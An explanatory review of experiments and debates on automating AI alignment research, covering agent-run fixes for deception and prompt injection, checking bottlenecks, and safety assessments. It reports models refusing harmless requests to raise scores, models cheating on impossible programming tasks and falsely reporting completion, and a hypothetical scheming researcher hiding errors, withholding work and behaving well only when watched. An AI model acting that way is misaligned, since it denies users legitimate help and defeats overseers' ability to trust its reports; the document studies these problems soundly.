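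The improvements varied widely in size. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score, while the best for sycophancy closed only 26%. Using several benchmarks was also essential. When a team worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks the team hadn't seen, one score barely moved and the other got worse.

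Some of the later progress may not have made the models any safer. The researchers audited methods from different parts of the deception leaderboard on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, where a method from the middle achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. The researchers checked only four methods for each failure, so they can't tell whether progress had stopped or slowed.

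The fixes also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. In the blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner wrote that the best methods preserved the models' general abilities, but in the paper they wrote "largely preserves". Their check for lost ability missed the declines in instruction-following because it used only 200 test prompts, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

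### How the agents compared with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked in the field for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

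Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between the people and the agents, because the people had a much harder task. Each person had to submit an idea without seeing it run, while the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without making the model too much worse at other things. An agent would have seen that problem and adjusted its method.

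The humans' and agents' ideas were sometimes very similar. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The agents' method adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement planted in the text is true. The model has to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything it reads.

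The researchers also tested whether agents do better when they start from a human idea. They ran 30 teams that began with a human idea and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a smaller test on jailbreaks, they gave each of five agents a different human idea. The team's ideas were more varied at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and the final result was no better.

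That doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because every team had read the same survey of research by people, and agents could abandon their starting idea after giving it a fair try. Agents also followed earlier work closely. Sycophancy was an extreme case, where 98% of methods used variations on one published approach. Proposing another idea of the same kind adds little when a team of agents can try 150 of them.

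The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much the agents would have gained from thinking faster. If five agents tried 150 methods in the full 48 hours, each agent spent about 96 minutes per method. Training took up to 30 of those minutes, and the agent also had to wait for its model's score. Even an agent that thought instantly could therefore have tried only about three times as many methods, or fewer once we include scoring time.

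### From small models to Claude

Chen and colleagues also gave twelve agents a week to work on each of two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each agent had eight H100 chips and tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, including deception and help with self-harm. On Petri's scale of 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the average rating fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the first model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the second.

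Models could score higher by refusing more requests. The highest-scoring version of GLM scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests, while the best version that passed all the checks scored 22. The researchers had foreseen this and added a test for it, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected versions. More time didn't help much. On Qwen, the winning version came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 versions beat it while passing the checks.

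Another test was closer to what a lab would want from automated alignment research, which is for today's model to help align its successor. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its finished models. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data.

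In about 60 hours, an AI researcher tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Developers of published open models have used from 300,000 to more than a million human or automated preference comparisons.

The agents did better here than when the April team tried their idea on a production model, probably in part because the agent worked on the large model directly and could discard whatever failed. In April, the researchers took a method from a small model without knowing whether it would still work on the production model. But the 65% is a score on the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to do better on, so it may overstate the improvement. Anthropic's full training also has to cover behaviour outside these ten failures, which the comparison doesn't count in the released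 model's favour.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 90% on it, because a higher score would leave little room to improve. A model that lied once in 10,000 conversations would score almost perfectly, so an agent would have nothing to work on. The agent would also have no score to improve for a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

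The unseen benchmarks were also fairly close to the ones the agents had worked on, because the researchers deliberately chose benchmarks that tested the same cause of bad behaviour in a new setting. For deception, they tested whether a model lies under pressure. They treat lying on instruction as a separate problem, which a fix for lying under pressure might not solve. Scheming, where a model lies to protect its own hidden objective, would be a third problem, and the researchers didn't choose any of their five target models for having such an objective.

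The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last. Anthropic notes that further reinforcement learning on other tasks might undo them. This is a practical concern for labs that want to fix a model's behaviour and then keep training it to write better software.

### Tasks for practising safety research

Labs improve their models at capabilities research partly by giving them tasks with a score to raise. In November, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposed doing the same for safety research, with one large benchmark covering many kinds of work. Its tasks might include finding a hidden flaw in a model or making one harder to jailbreak. Researchers could use the benchmark to decide which work to delegate to which model, and labs could compete for the top score. It might also help them notice when a capable model is deliberately underperforming. So far, the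 benchmark has not been built and there are no results.

A small experiment from the same week shows what one of the tasks could look like. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) started with a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They gave GPT 6.1 Sol one graphics chip and 12 hours to repair the model. The agent could test its work on 338 questions any number of times, and the researchers held back another 337 for the final test. An AI judge graded each answer three times.

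| On the final questions | Google's release | With refusals removed | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |
| Helped with harmful requests | 3.9% | 70.9% | 0.2% |
| Refused harmless requests | 2.3% | 0% | 7.2% |

The repaired model had by far the best combined score, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 7.2 points on the final questions, exceeding the five-point limit the researchers had set. It had stayed within that limit on the practice questions, which came from the same two public benchmarks, so it failed even though the final test was not very different. The agent was also restoring behaviour that Google's developers had already achieved once.

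*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), a narrower benchmark available since September, tested agents on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into 131,072 "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, such as text in Portuguese. For each of 20 concepts, the agent had to find the best matching feature by writing sample texts and seeing which features responded.

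The best of ten agents scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features that experts had selected. The best agent scored 92.9 at telling the concept apart from similar ones, close to the 98.9 for the experts' features. Finding a feature that would make the model write about the concept when someone turned it up was much harder, and the top score was 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. During their search, the agents could measure how strongly a feature responded to a text, but they had to infer what would happen when it was turned up.

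### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when they don't have a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind most of the August results, on the main research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each paper, Claude had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed Claude's two papers as they would conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

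The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, decided the ideas had failed, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human authors later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of designing better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

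Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and newer models may do better. Still, the contrast with the August study is striking because most of the work there used the same model. Agents in that study could use a score after each training run to tell whether an idea was worth pursuing, while agents on the open-ended projects had to judge this for themselves and did so poorly.

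The successful experiments also depended on short training runs. If each of the 150 attempts at a failure had taken three days instead of half an hour, five agents with one chip each would have needed about 90 days. Some failures may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities once these are the failures that matter, because capabilities researchers can get feedback more easily.

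For every problem, people had also decided before the agents began which behaviour was bad, how to measure it, and what a method was not allowed to do. Wen and colleagues expect designing such measures to become the main limit on alignment research as agents take over proposing and testing ideas. Agents can already do part of this design work. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a person describes in one sentence what a benchmark should test, and an agent writes the tasks, reference answers and grading rules.

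AI models have more trouble deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

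## Can results be checked as fast as they are produced?

When researchers can produce results quickly, progress depends on how fast somebody can check them. Suppose a researcher needs 40 days to produce a result and a colleague needs five days to check it, so one checker can keep up with eight researchers. If those eight think 50 times faster and never wait for an experiment, but checking still takes five days, they produce ten results a day and the lab needs 50 checkers. If it still has only one, 98% of the results go unchecked. Even a result that goes straight to an available checker takes 5.8 days instead of 45, which is less than eight times faster.

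The lab could use some results unchecked, or have AI do the checking too. The risk depends on the kind of research, because only some mistakes show up quickly.

### What a checker has to go on

Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people can judge it. The easiest to judge is what he calls "number go up" research, where people only have to see whether a measurement improved. An agent does this kind of research when it tries to make a model cheat less often on programming tests. Checking its work takes about as long as running the test, although agents can raise a score without solving the problem.

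In "normal science", people ask whether an experiment was sound, whether the explanation fits the data, and what else it predicts. Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have good methods for checking proofs. One of his alignment examples is the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models trained on insecure code become misaligned more generally. One possible explanation is that the model learns to see itself as malicious. A sceptic can test this by training another model on the same code, but with a harmless reason for writing it, such as a class on security. If that model becomes just as misaligned, the explanation is probably wrong.

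In conceptual research, people can check a claim only by thinking and arguing about it, without seeing the answer. Carlsmith's examples of such research include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that training produces a model with its own goals.

Research counts as conceptual in this sense only if people have to judge it before they can test it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. AI debate was a conceptual proposal in 2018, and researchers can now run experiments on it.

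Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking the first two kinds. Alignment researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists because they can examine and alter the inside of a network and run experiments at the speed of a computer. He is more worried about conceptual research, where careful thought is a weak test of whether an idea is right. Alignment researchers still disagree about which of the field's existing work is good.

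### Does ordinary science avoid this problem?

In a reply to Carlsmith (in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*), John Wentworth, the theorist who works on natural latents, objected that ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual insight too. For example, he had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release as signals. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. As far as he could tell, the shorter figure came from measuring how fast the chemical clears from the gap between two cells and assuming that reabsorption clears it. Wentworth thinks most of it drifts out of the gap.

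Repeating either experiment would give the same number. A scientist who trusted only repeatable results might conclude that biology is messy and the answer depends on the method. To find the mistake, someone has to ask what the experiment really measured. Wentworth assumes by default that machine-learning researchers aren't measuring what they think they are. When he asked language models to summarize papers, he expected them to repeat the researchers' misunderstandings.

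Carlsmith replied that his categories depend on how people can judge a claim, whatever kind of thinking produced it. If an AI suggested that the chemical drifts away, biologists could probably find an experiment to test the idea. Wentworth answered that this works only if the AI raises the problem. He can usually check whether a flaw that a model finds in a paper is real, but he can't check that a favorable review from the model has missed nothing.

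Carlsmith responded that other sciences and capabilities research face the same difficulty, and that companies that want to automate those fields will have a strong commercial reason to solve it. He did not think the difficulty would make alignment harder than those fields. Another participant, Ryan Greenblatt, suggested that an AI might only need to be about as good as human researchers at raising important points.

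A lab could test for that by planting flaws in sound papers and counting how many the AI finds. If it finds 90 out of 100, it probably misses about a tenth of flaws like those. But people can only plant the kinds of flaws they already know about, and nobody would have thought to plant the one in Wentworth's example until someone had noticed the assumption behind it. Experiments make alignment research easier to check than philosophy, but a successful replication doesn't settle what the result means.

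### Checking the work or the worker

A reader can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics. They can also find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls the first output-focused evaluation and the second process-focused evaluation. People usually combine them. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence, which could easily make up the details.

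When researchers review a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They know less about what an AI was trying to do. It might have learned to write what reviewers like to read, or to find loopholes in the tests they use. So reviewers may have to read an AI's paper more closely than a person's, while also having many more papers to read.

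Process-focused evaluation could save much of that effort, because people can use what they learn about one model to judge thousands of its papers. Carlsmith gives the example of training an AI on physics problems that people can easily grade, then testing it on harder problems that they can still grade. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to grade. They can also check its reasoning and internal activity for signs that it is trying to deceive them. They would have to repeat at least some of this work for each new model.

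Carlsmith proposes that labs automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. He suggests several experiments:

- Physicists who don't know string theory try to reproduce recent results in the field with the help of an AI that has never seen them.
- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether readers who missed them can find them with AI help.
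- An AI trained only on data up to a certain date forecasts what happened next, and researchers compare different ways for people to judge its forecasts.

This order works only if the empirical stage doesn't depend on much conceptual research that people can't check. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major advances of that kind. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't necessarily require doing much physics first. But he admits that deciding whether the MVP is safe is partly a conceptual problem, because people have to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. Four researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute worry most about that step.

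### How a safety assessment could mislead everyone

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automated alignment research could end in disaster even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They imagine a series of agents, each helping people align a slightly more capable successor. Before deploying the next agent, the lab needs an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the agent isn't scheming. If the researchers have failed to align it but believe they have succeeded, they will deploy it when they could have stopped.

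Alignment is hard to measure directly, because a lab would have to put an advanced AI in a position to do serious harm and see what it did. Researchers therefore study proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the AI's behaviour when the stakes are real. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning it has no clear standard of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

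This premise would hold just as well if all the researchers were human. It is strongest for an AI far more capable than any people have used. For a successor only slightly better than the current model, the current model's behaviour in millions of real conversations is useful evidence, as long as the developers trained both in much the same way. Even then, the evidence won't cover the successor's new abilities.

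The lab also has to combine evidence from many studies, whose errors may be related. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find evidence against scheming but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the lab starts with an even chance that the next agent is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 10%.

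Another 90 papers based on the same theory would leave the probability at 10%, while halving the doubt about the theory would lower it to 5%. A lab with fast researchers could easily produce them and mistakenly feel much safer.

Some connections between papers are hard to find, because three papers can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them look related. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every study that assumed agents couldn't do this becomes unreliable at once.

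Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that combining evidence would be easier if a few decisive experiments could settle the question. The lab could ask an agent to choose the most important papers, but would then have to trust its choice. Engineers who assess other dangerous systems also have to combine related evidence. One method they use is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how claims depend on one another, which helps with connections people already know about.

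### Would humanlike mistakes be easier to find?

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in AI alignment research to be harder to spot than the errors human researchers make. How far each reason applies to a fast, humanlike AI researcher depends on whether the problem comes from how the AI thinks, how developers trained it, or how much it produces.

AI agents may make alien mistakes, which people rarely make and don't look for. For example, an agent writing a test for scheming might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Humanlike reasoning would help most here, because reviewers have long experience of human mistakes. But reviewers also share human blind spots. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and a reviewer who believed this would not have objected to a paper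 that assumed it.

An AI may also rely on arguments that people can't follow. One that thinks like a person, and no better, should produce arguments that people can understand in principle. But with a speed factor of 50, it could spend 50 subjective years on one argument in one calendar year, and reviewers would have to follow it at normal speed. The Riemann proof, which nobody fully understands yet, already poses this problem.

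Training an agent on reviewers' feedback can make its remaining errors harder to find. Suppose its papers contain 100 errors and reviewers notice 90. If training teaches the agent to avoid those 90, its papers improve, but reviewers catch none of the ten errors that remain. The number of hidden errors can grow if training also rewards a convincing wrong answer more than an honest "I don't know".

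This problem comes from training, so humanlike thinking doesn't prevent it. If developers taught a language model to imitate a good researcher and then trained it further on reviewers' ratings, it would still have the problem. An emulated person who never went through such training would avoid it.

The last two reasons are that AI researchers make more correlated errors and produce more research. A thousand copies of one humanlike researcher share that researcher's blind spots, so making each copy more humanlike doesn't make their errors more independent, though using several different models might. A higher speed factor increases the volume of research, so reviewers have to hurry or leave more of it unread, and a larger body of evidence can hide more connections.

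Developers won't necessarily get humanlike reasoning by default either. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats it as a goal they should deliberately pursue. Today's agents make mistakes that would be strange in a human colleague. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests from spring 2026 on programming tasks. When the task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing it in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily, but that may become more difficult when the tasks are harder to check.

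### Why trial and error may not be enough

Scientists often judge new ideas badly, but physicists have made enormous progress by testing one another's work. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think this works less well in fields such as psychology, where it is hard to test a claim conclusively. They fear that alignment researchers could discover a mistake by deploying a dangerous AI.

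Their colleague Charlie Griffin describes the problem as a trade-off between feedback that is safe and feedback that is direct. Testing a drug in a dish is safe, but doctors learn less from it than from giving the drug to a patient. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), he imagines training an AI to make money. The developers could reward it for profits in a simulated market, then for profits with real money, and finally for raising the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and risks a larger loss, but the company can often lose money and try again. Developers can't use this kind of trial and error with a misaligned superintelligence, because deploying it would cause a catastrophe that left them no chance to adjust its training.

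Griffin thinks much depends on how gradually AI improves and how well lessons from today's models apply to much more capable ones. If a mistake causes visible trouble in a model too weak to do great harm, researchers can fix it in time. Users notice flattery, for example, and complain about it. Trial and error fails for mistakes that stay hidden until a model is capable enough to do serious damage. For example, a training method might make models behave well only while they believe someone is watching.

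*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues, more optimistically, that safety research isn't drastically different from other research. That fits today's systems fairly well. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can often catch current models misbehaving, because the models write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways. Their co-author Geoffrey Irving expects this to change. In a 2026 interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he describes a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. People can usually tell whether a model's work is good and correct its mistakes before the shift, but afterwards models increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

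One reader of the paper raised a different objection: people will notice that some AI research is bad without knowing which parts, so they will trust all of it less. A lab might have millions of AI papers that look as good as human ones, but learn only as much from them as from a few thousand human papers. In that case, the main harm from poor checking is lost speed. A lab that produces 50 times as much research but gives each result a tenth of the usual weight learns five times as fast.

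That is the safer way to fail, and careful people would probably choose it. But a company in a hurry to release its next model has a reason to trust favourable results. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* also warns that people already miss errors in the output of today's models and could become complacent after a smooth start.

### Faster ways to check

A lab can avoid both kinds of failure only if it finds faster ways to check research. The four main candidates differ in what people would still have to judge.

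| Method | What it can check quickly | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether a theorem follows from its assumptions | Whether the theorem describes the real system |
| Replication | Whether luck or a bug produced the result | What the experiment measured |
| AI reviewers | Large numbers of papers, for familiar mistakes | Whatever the AI author and the AI reviewer both miss |
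| Scalable oversight | Claims that divide into simpler parts | How much weight each part deserves |

Machine-checked proof saves by far the most human time, as the quick check of the Riemann proof showed, though people still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Resolution, the organization Irving co-founded, is betting on theory partly because it should help people filter automated research. Resolution says "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but it has not yet shown this for alignment, where most of the evidence in a safety assessment would come from experiments.

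Agents can repeat those experiments without much human help. The most useful replications change something, as when researchers in the two large experiments of 2026 tried the agents' methods on bigger models. But a replication needs its own training runs. If the original took four weeks to train, checking it takes another four, unless the lab pays to run both at the same time. A wrong assumption can also survive any number of exact repetitions, as the nerve-cell example shows.

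A researcher who discussed the paper with its authors has been building a tool to help people check many agents' work. Each agent states its hypothesis in advance and supplies a script that repeats its experiment with one click. The tool also shows which projects share a dataset, so people know which results to doubt if the data turn out to be faulty. The researcher hasn't yet found a version he prefers to his usual way of working with agents.

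AI reviewers can read as fast as AI authors write, and they already find real problems. They found some in the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues had agents write. But a review improves the research only if the author acts on it, and those agents mostly didn't. AI models are also less reliable at judging which projects are worth doing.

Adding AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if they are copies that miss the same errors, 20% still get through. A lab would gain more from a reviewer built by another developer than from a second copy of its own.

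Scalable oversight has had mixed results with human judges, and some work may be too hard for it. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AIs debate the research. He thinks evaluation is considerably easier when the AI is only as good as top human experts, which is all an alignment MVP has to be.

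A debate typically breaks a claim into logical steps, and if every step is right, so is the claim. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment instead combines probabilities with correlated errors, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine these once the assessment has been split up. Some parts will also need difficult expert judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to the next agent. Dividing up the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

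They suggest an experiment that could reduce the amount people have to read. One agent would condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture its findings. Another agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. If it succeeded, people could concentrate on checking the new studies, which would save a great deal of time. But if the original papers all contained the same mistake, the new studies could repeat it and the second agent's predictions could still match. The lab would need to test the method on research that contains known errors.

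*Automation collapse* points out that there are not yet well-developed arguments that people could recognize correct automated safety work. Such an argument might also apply to a more limited system, in which people define more of the structure and the safety of the process is easier to analyse. A lab using this system might lose some speed but be able to check more of the result.

### If the researcher is scheming

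So far, the mistakes have been honest ones, or at worst attempts to please the reviewer. A scheming AI might deliberately make its errors hard to find. It might also hold back good research, which reviewers could fail to notice even if they caught every act of sabotage. If it behaved well whenever people studied it, process-focused evaluation would be much less useful. People would then have to rely mainly on checking the work itself, to a higher standard than scientists normally need with their colleagues. Carlsmith thinks current models are unlikely to be scheming, and that the first AIs able to do top-level alignment research may not be either. If they are, he would first look for another plan, such as slowing development. He regards getting research from a schemer as a dangerous, temporary option, and has more hope for experiments and proofs than for conceptual work.

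## Which research agendas would gain most?

How much a research agenda gains from fast researchers depends mainly on how much of the work is thinking and how easy the results are to check. In January 2026, Jan Wehner published ratings of ten AI research areas that cover both factors. He wanted to forecast which areas AI would speed up tenfold first, and whether safety areas would reach that speedup before capabilities areas.

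### Ten areas, seven factors

Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher rating means AI should be able to speed up the area more easily.

| Factor | Weight | What a high rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | Researchers can easily tell success from failure |
| Labour rather than compute | 2.5 | The area is short of researchers, not chips |
| Creativity | 1.5 | The work is mostly engineering and needs few new insights |
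| Task length | 1.0 | The work divides into short tasks |
| Economic incentive | 0.5 | AI companies want to automate the area |
| Scheming risk | 0.4 | A scheming AI is unlikely to sabotage the work |
| Training data | 0.2 | Many papers and open codebases exist |

Among the safety areas, dangerous-capability evaluations had the highest total, 5.93. AI control, which tries to prevent harm from an AI even if it is misaligned, had 5.78, followed by interpretability at 5.53, scalable oversight at 4.76 and alignment theory at 4.04. The five safety areas averaged 5.21 and the five capabilities areas 6.45. Wehner concluded that most capabilities research would reach a tenfold speed-up before safety research, except for work on better algorithms for pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, because it needs so much compute.

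The ratings are much rougher than their two decimal places suggest. Wehner spent about a week on the forecast. He skimmed papers, read AI-written reports on how researchers in each area spend their time, and asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own ratings. His judgement counts for five-eighths of each rating and the language models' for the rest. He is unsure of the weights, and the results are sensitive to them. His model also leaves out how easily people can work on an area in parallel and where a project has to wait for humans.

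### If the researcher is already humanlike

Several of Wehner's factors are about how soon AI will be able to do the work. Alignment theory gets 2.12 for task length, because its problems don't divide into short tasks, and 1.50 for creativity, because it needs so many new ideas. Those are good reasons to doubt today's agents, which did all the engineering but failed at the open-ended questions Kirgis and colleagues gave them. But a fast humanlike researcher can, by definition, work on a problem for months and have ideas about as good as a skilled person's. The number of papers available to train such a researcher also no longer matters once it exists.

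Scheming risk still matters because it affects whether a lab gets honest work, and economic incentive still matters because it affects which work the lab asks for. Capabilities areas average 9.13 on economic incentive and safety areas average 3.95, so a company that follows its commercial interests will put most of its fast researchers on capabilities. But neither factor changes how quickly an honest researcher finishes a safety project once the company assigns it.

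That leaves labour and feedback. The averages in this table are based on Wehner's ratings for only these two factors, equally weighted, and are not his own.

| | Safety areas | Capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|
| Labour rather than compute | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Feedback quality | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Average of the two | 5.75 | 5.98 |

Capabilities research still leads, but by less than a quarter of a point, down from 1.24 points. Safety research would lead if the feedback rating for capabilities research were half a point lower. One reader of Wehner's forecast expects capabilities feedback to get worse, because once an AI does well at most week-long tasks, testing it on difficult tasks also takes weeks, and researchers have to speed up the tests or find a faster substitute. Safety researchers already have to rely on substitutes. Chen and colleagues worry instead that safety feedback will get worse,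 because the alignment failures left to fix will be the ones that take days to observe.

An ordinary average also lets a high rating on one factor offset a low rating on the other. That overstates the gain, because results that arrive 50 times sooner are of little use if nobody can tell which are right. The geometric mean, which a low rating pulls down more, is 5.1 for safety and 5.7 for capabilities. Alignment theory has the lowest geometric mean of the ten areas.

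Alignment theory has the most extreme pair of ratings, 10 for labour and 1.38 for feedback. Theorists need almost no computing power, so more thinking is nearly the only thing that could speed them up. But there is no final test of whether their definitions are right. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that companies can ultimately measure capabilities by how much money AI earns, whereas people have to rely on fallible judgement to evaluate alignment.

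The labour rating only compares labour with compute, so it doesn't measure the thought-bound share of a project. An area that needs few chips but many human participants can still rate highly, so the rating probably overstates the thought-bound share of scalable oversight.

### Alignment theory and agent foundations

Agent foundations comes closest to pure thought. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) says he spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to state and prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next. He can't experiment on the powerful agents he wants to understand, because nobody has built one, and he doesn't think current models show the behaviour he studies. He thinks researchers already have enough facts about agents but don't yet understand them. He compares the field to computer science, where Alan Turing used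 reasoning to work out what machines can compute.

If Altair is right, a speed factor of 50 would make his work nearly 50 times faster. The closest he comes to an experiment is searching for earlier papers and discussing his ideas with colleagues, who could also be fast AIs.

One critic objects that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. The critic would test theories of agency on humans and on current models, which are easy to question, and especially wants to know how far either behaves like an agent. Another reader answered that Turing machines, information theory and much of Einstein's work began with thought alone. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them and threw out the ones that failed.

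This dispute has more bearing on whether the work can be checked than on how fast it can go. Questioning an existing model takes minutes or hours, so thinking would still take up most of the field's time even if its researchers did everything the critic wants. Without these tests, though, a fast researcher could spend a year building 50 years' worth of theory on a mistaken idea of what an agent is.

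Feedback on proofs has improved a lot since Wehner made his ratings. In May, Kearns and Roth (2026) reported in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools could write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch, and the much harder proofs of the autumn came with code that a computer could check. Proofs alone would now deserve a feedback rating close to 10. Definitions would rate lower, and Africa considers choosing them one of the main bottlenecks in alignment research.

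Wehner recommends turning more safety problems into ones with a score. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has done this for part of its agenda. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, its executive director, explains that ARC wants to predict how a neural network will behave by analysing how it works instead of running it. His example is a search algorithm that solves 99% of random problems when someone expected it to solve 1%. Mathematicians and physicists have nearly always eventually explained surprises like this, but nobody can yet do the same for a language model's success rate on a set of maths problems. With such an explanation, a lab might be able to tell that a model is truthful only while it believes it is in training.

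ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd have set up a competition on a much simpler version of the problem. Contestants get the weights of a network, the numbers that determine what it computes, and have to estimate each neuron's average activity. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and take the average, but halving the error that way takes about four times as many runs. Contestants try to get a better estimate from the weights with a comparable amount of computing. ARC's methods can do this for very wide networks but fail as the number of layers grows.

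An agent working on this problem can find out within minutes whether an idea helped. However, the contest starts with networks with random weights, and a method that works on those may fail on trained networks, which are what ARC ultimately cares about.

An ARC researcher wrote that its theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since joining as an intern in 2022. Christiano says language models can do more and more of ARC's technical work, and he is hiring someone to lead its automation. He is less confident about AI's conceptual research, which he thinks may remain "slop" produced to look good in the short term.

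ARC's plan depends on a bet that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. Christiano gives this less than even odds. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. At a speed factor of 50, those months would shrink to about four to seven days if the work were all thinking. Thinking faster wouldn't improve the odds, but ARC's researchers could move on to another approach almost a year sooner.

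### Interpretability

Much interpretability work follows set procedures that an AI can already carry out. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives the example of labelling a model's features. An AI reads the texts that activate a feature, suggests a label for what they have in common, and checks the label against other texts.

Small experiments are slightly harder to automate. For example, a researcher might change one mathematical function in the tool that finds the features, train the new version and compare it with the old one. Hobbhahn thinks such experiments are limited mainly by the labour of running them, and expects agents to take over many of them soon. One of his readers was already supervising a project in which agents tried variants of the tool and scored them on a standard benchmark.

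He expects entirely new approaches to be harder to automate than a typical capabilities project. They need both theoretical insight and skilled engineering, and as he understands it, researchers have struggled for about five years to agree on how to evaluate them. A fast researcher could propose a new approach every day, but someone would still have to decide which ones were improvements.

Most of the waiting is for computers to run a model on a large amount of text, record its activity and train a tool on the recordings. These steps usually take far less computing than training the model did. Researchers also need access to the model's weights, so those outside the labs usually work with open models.

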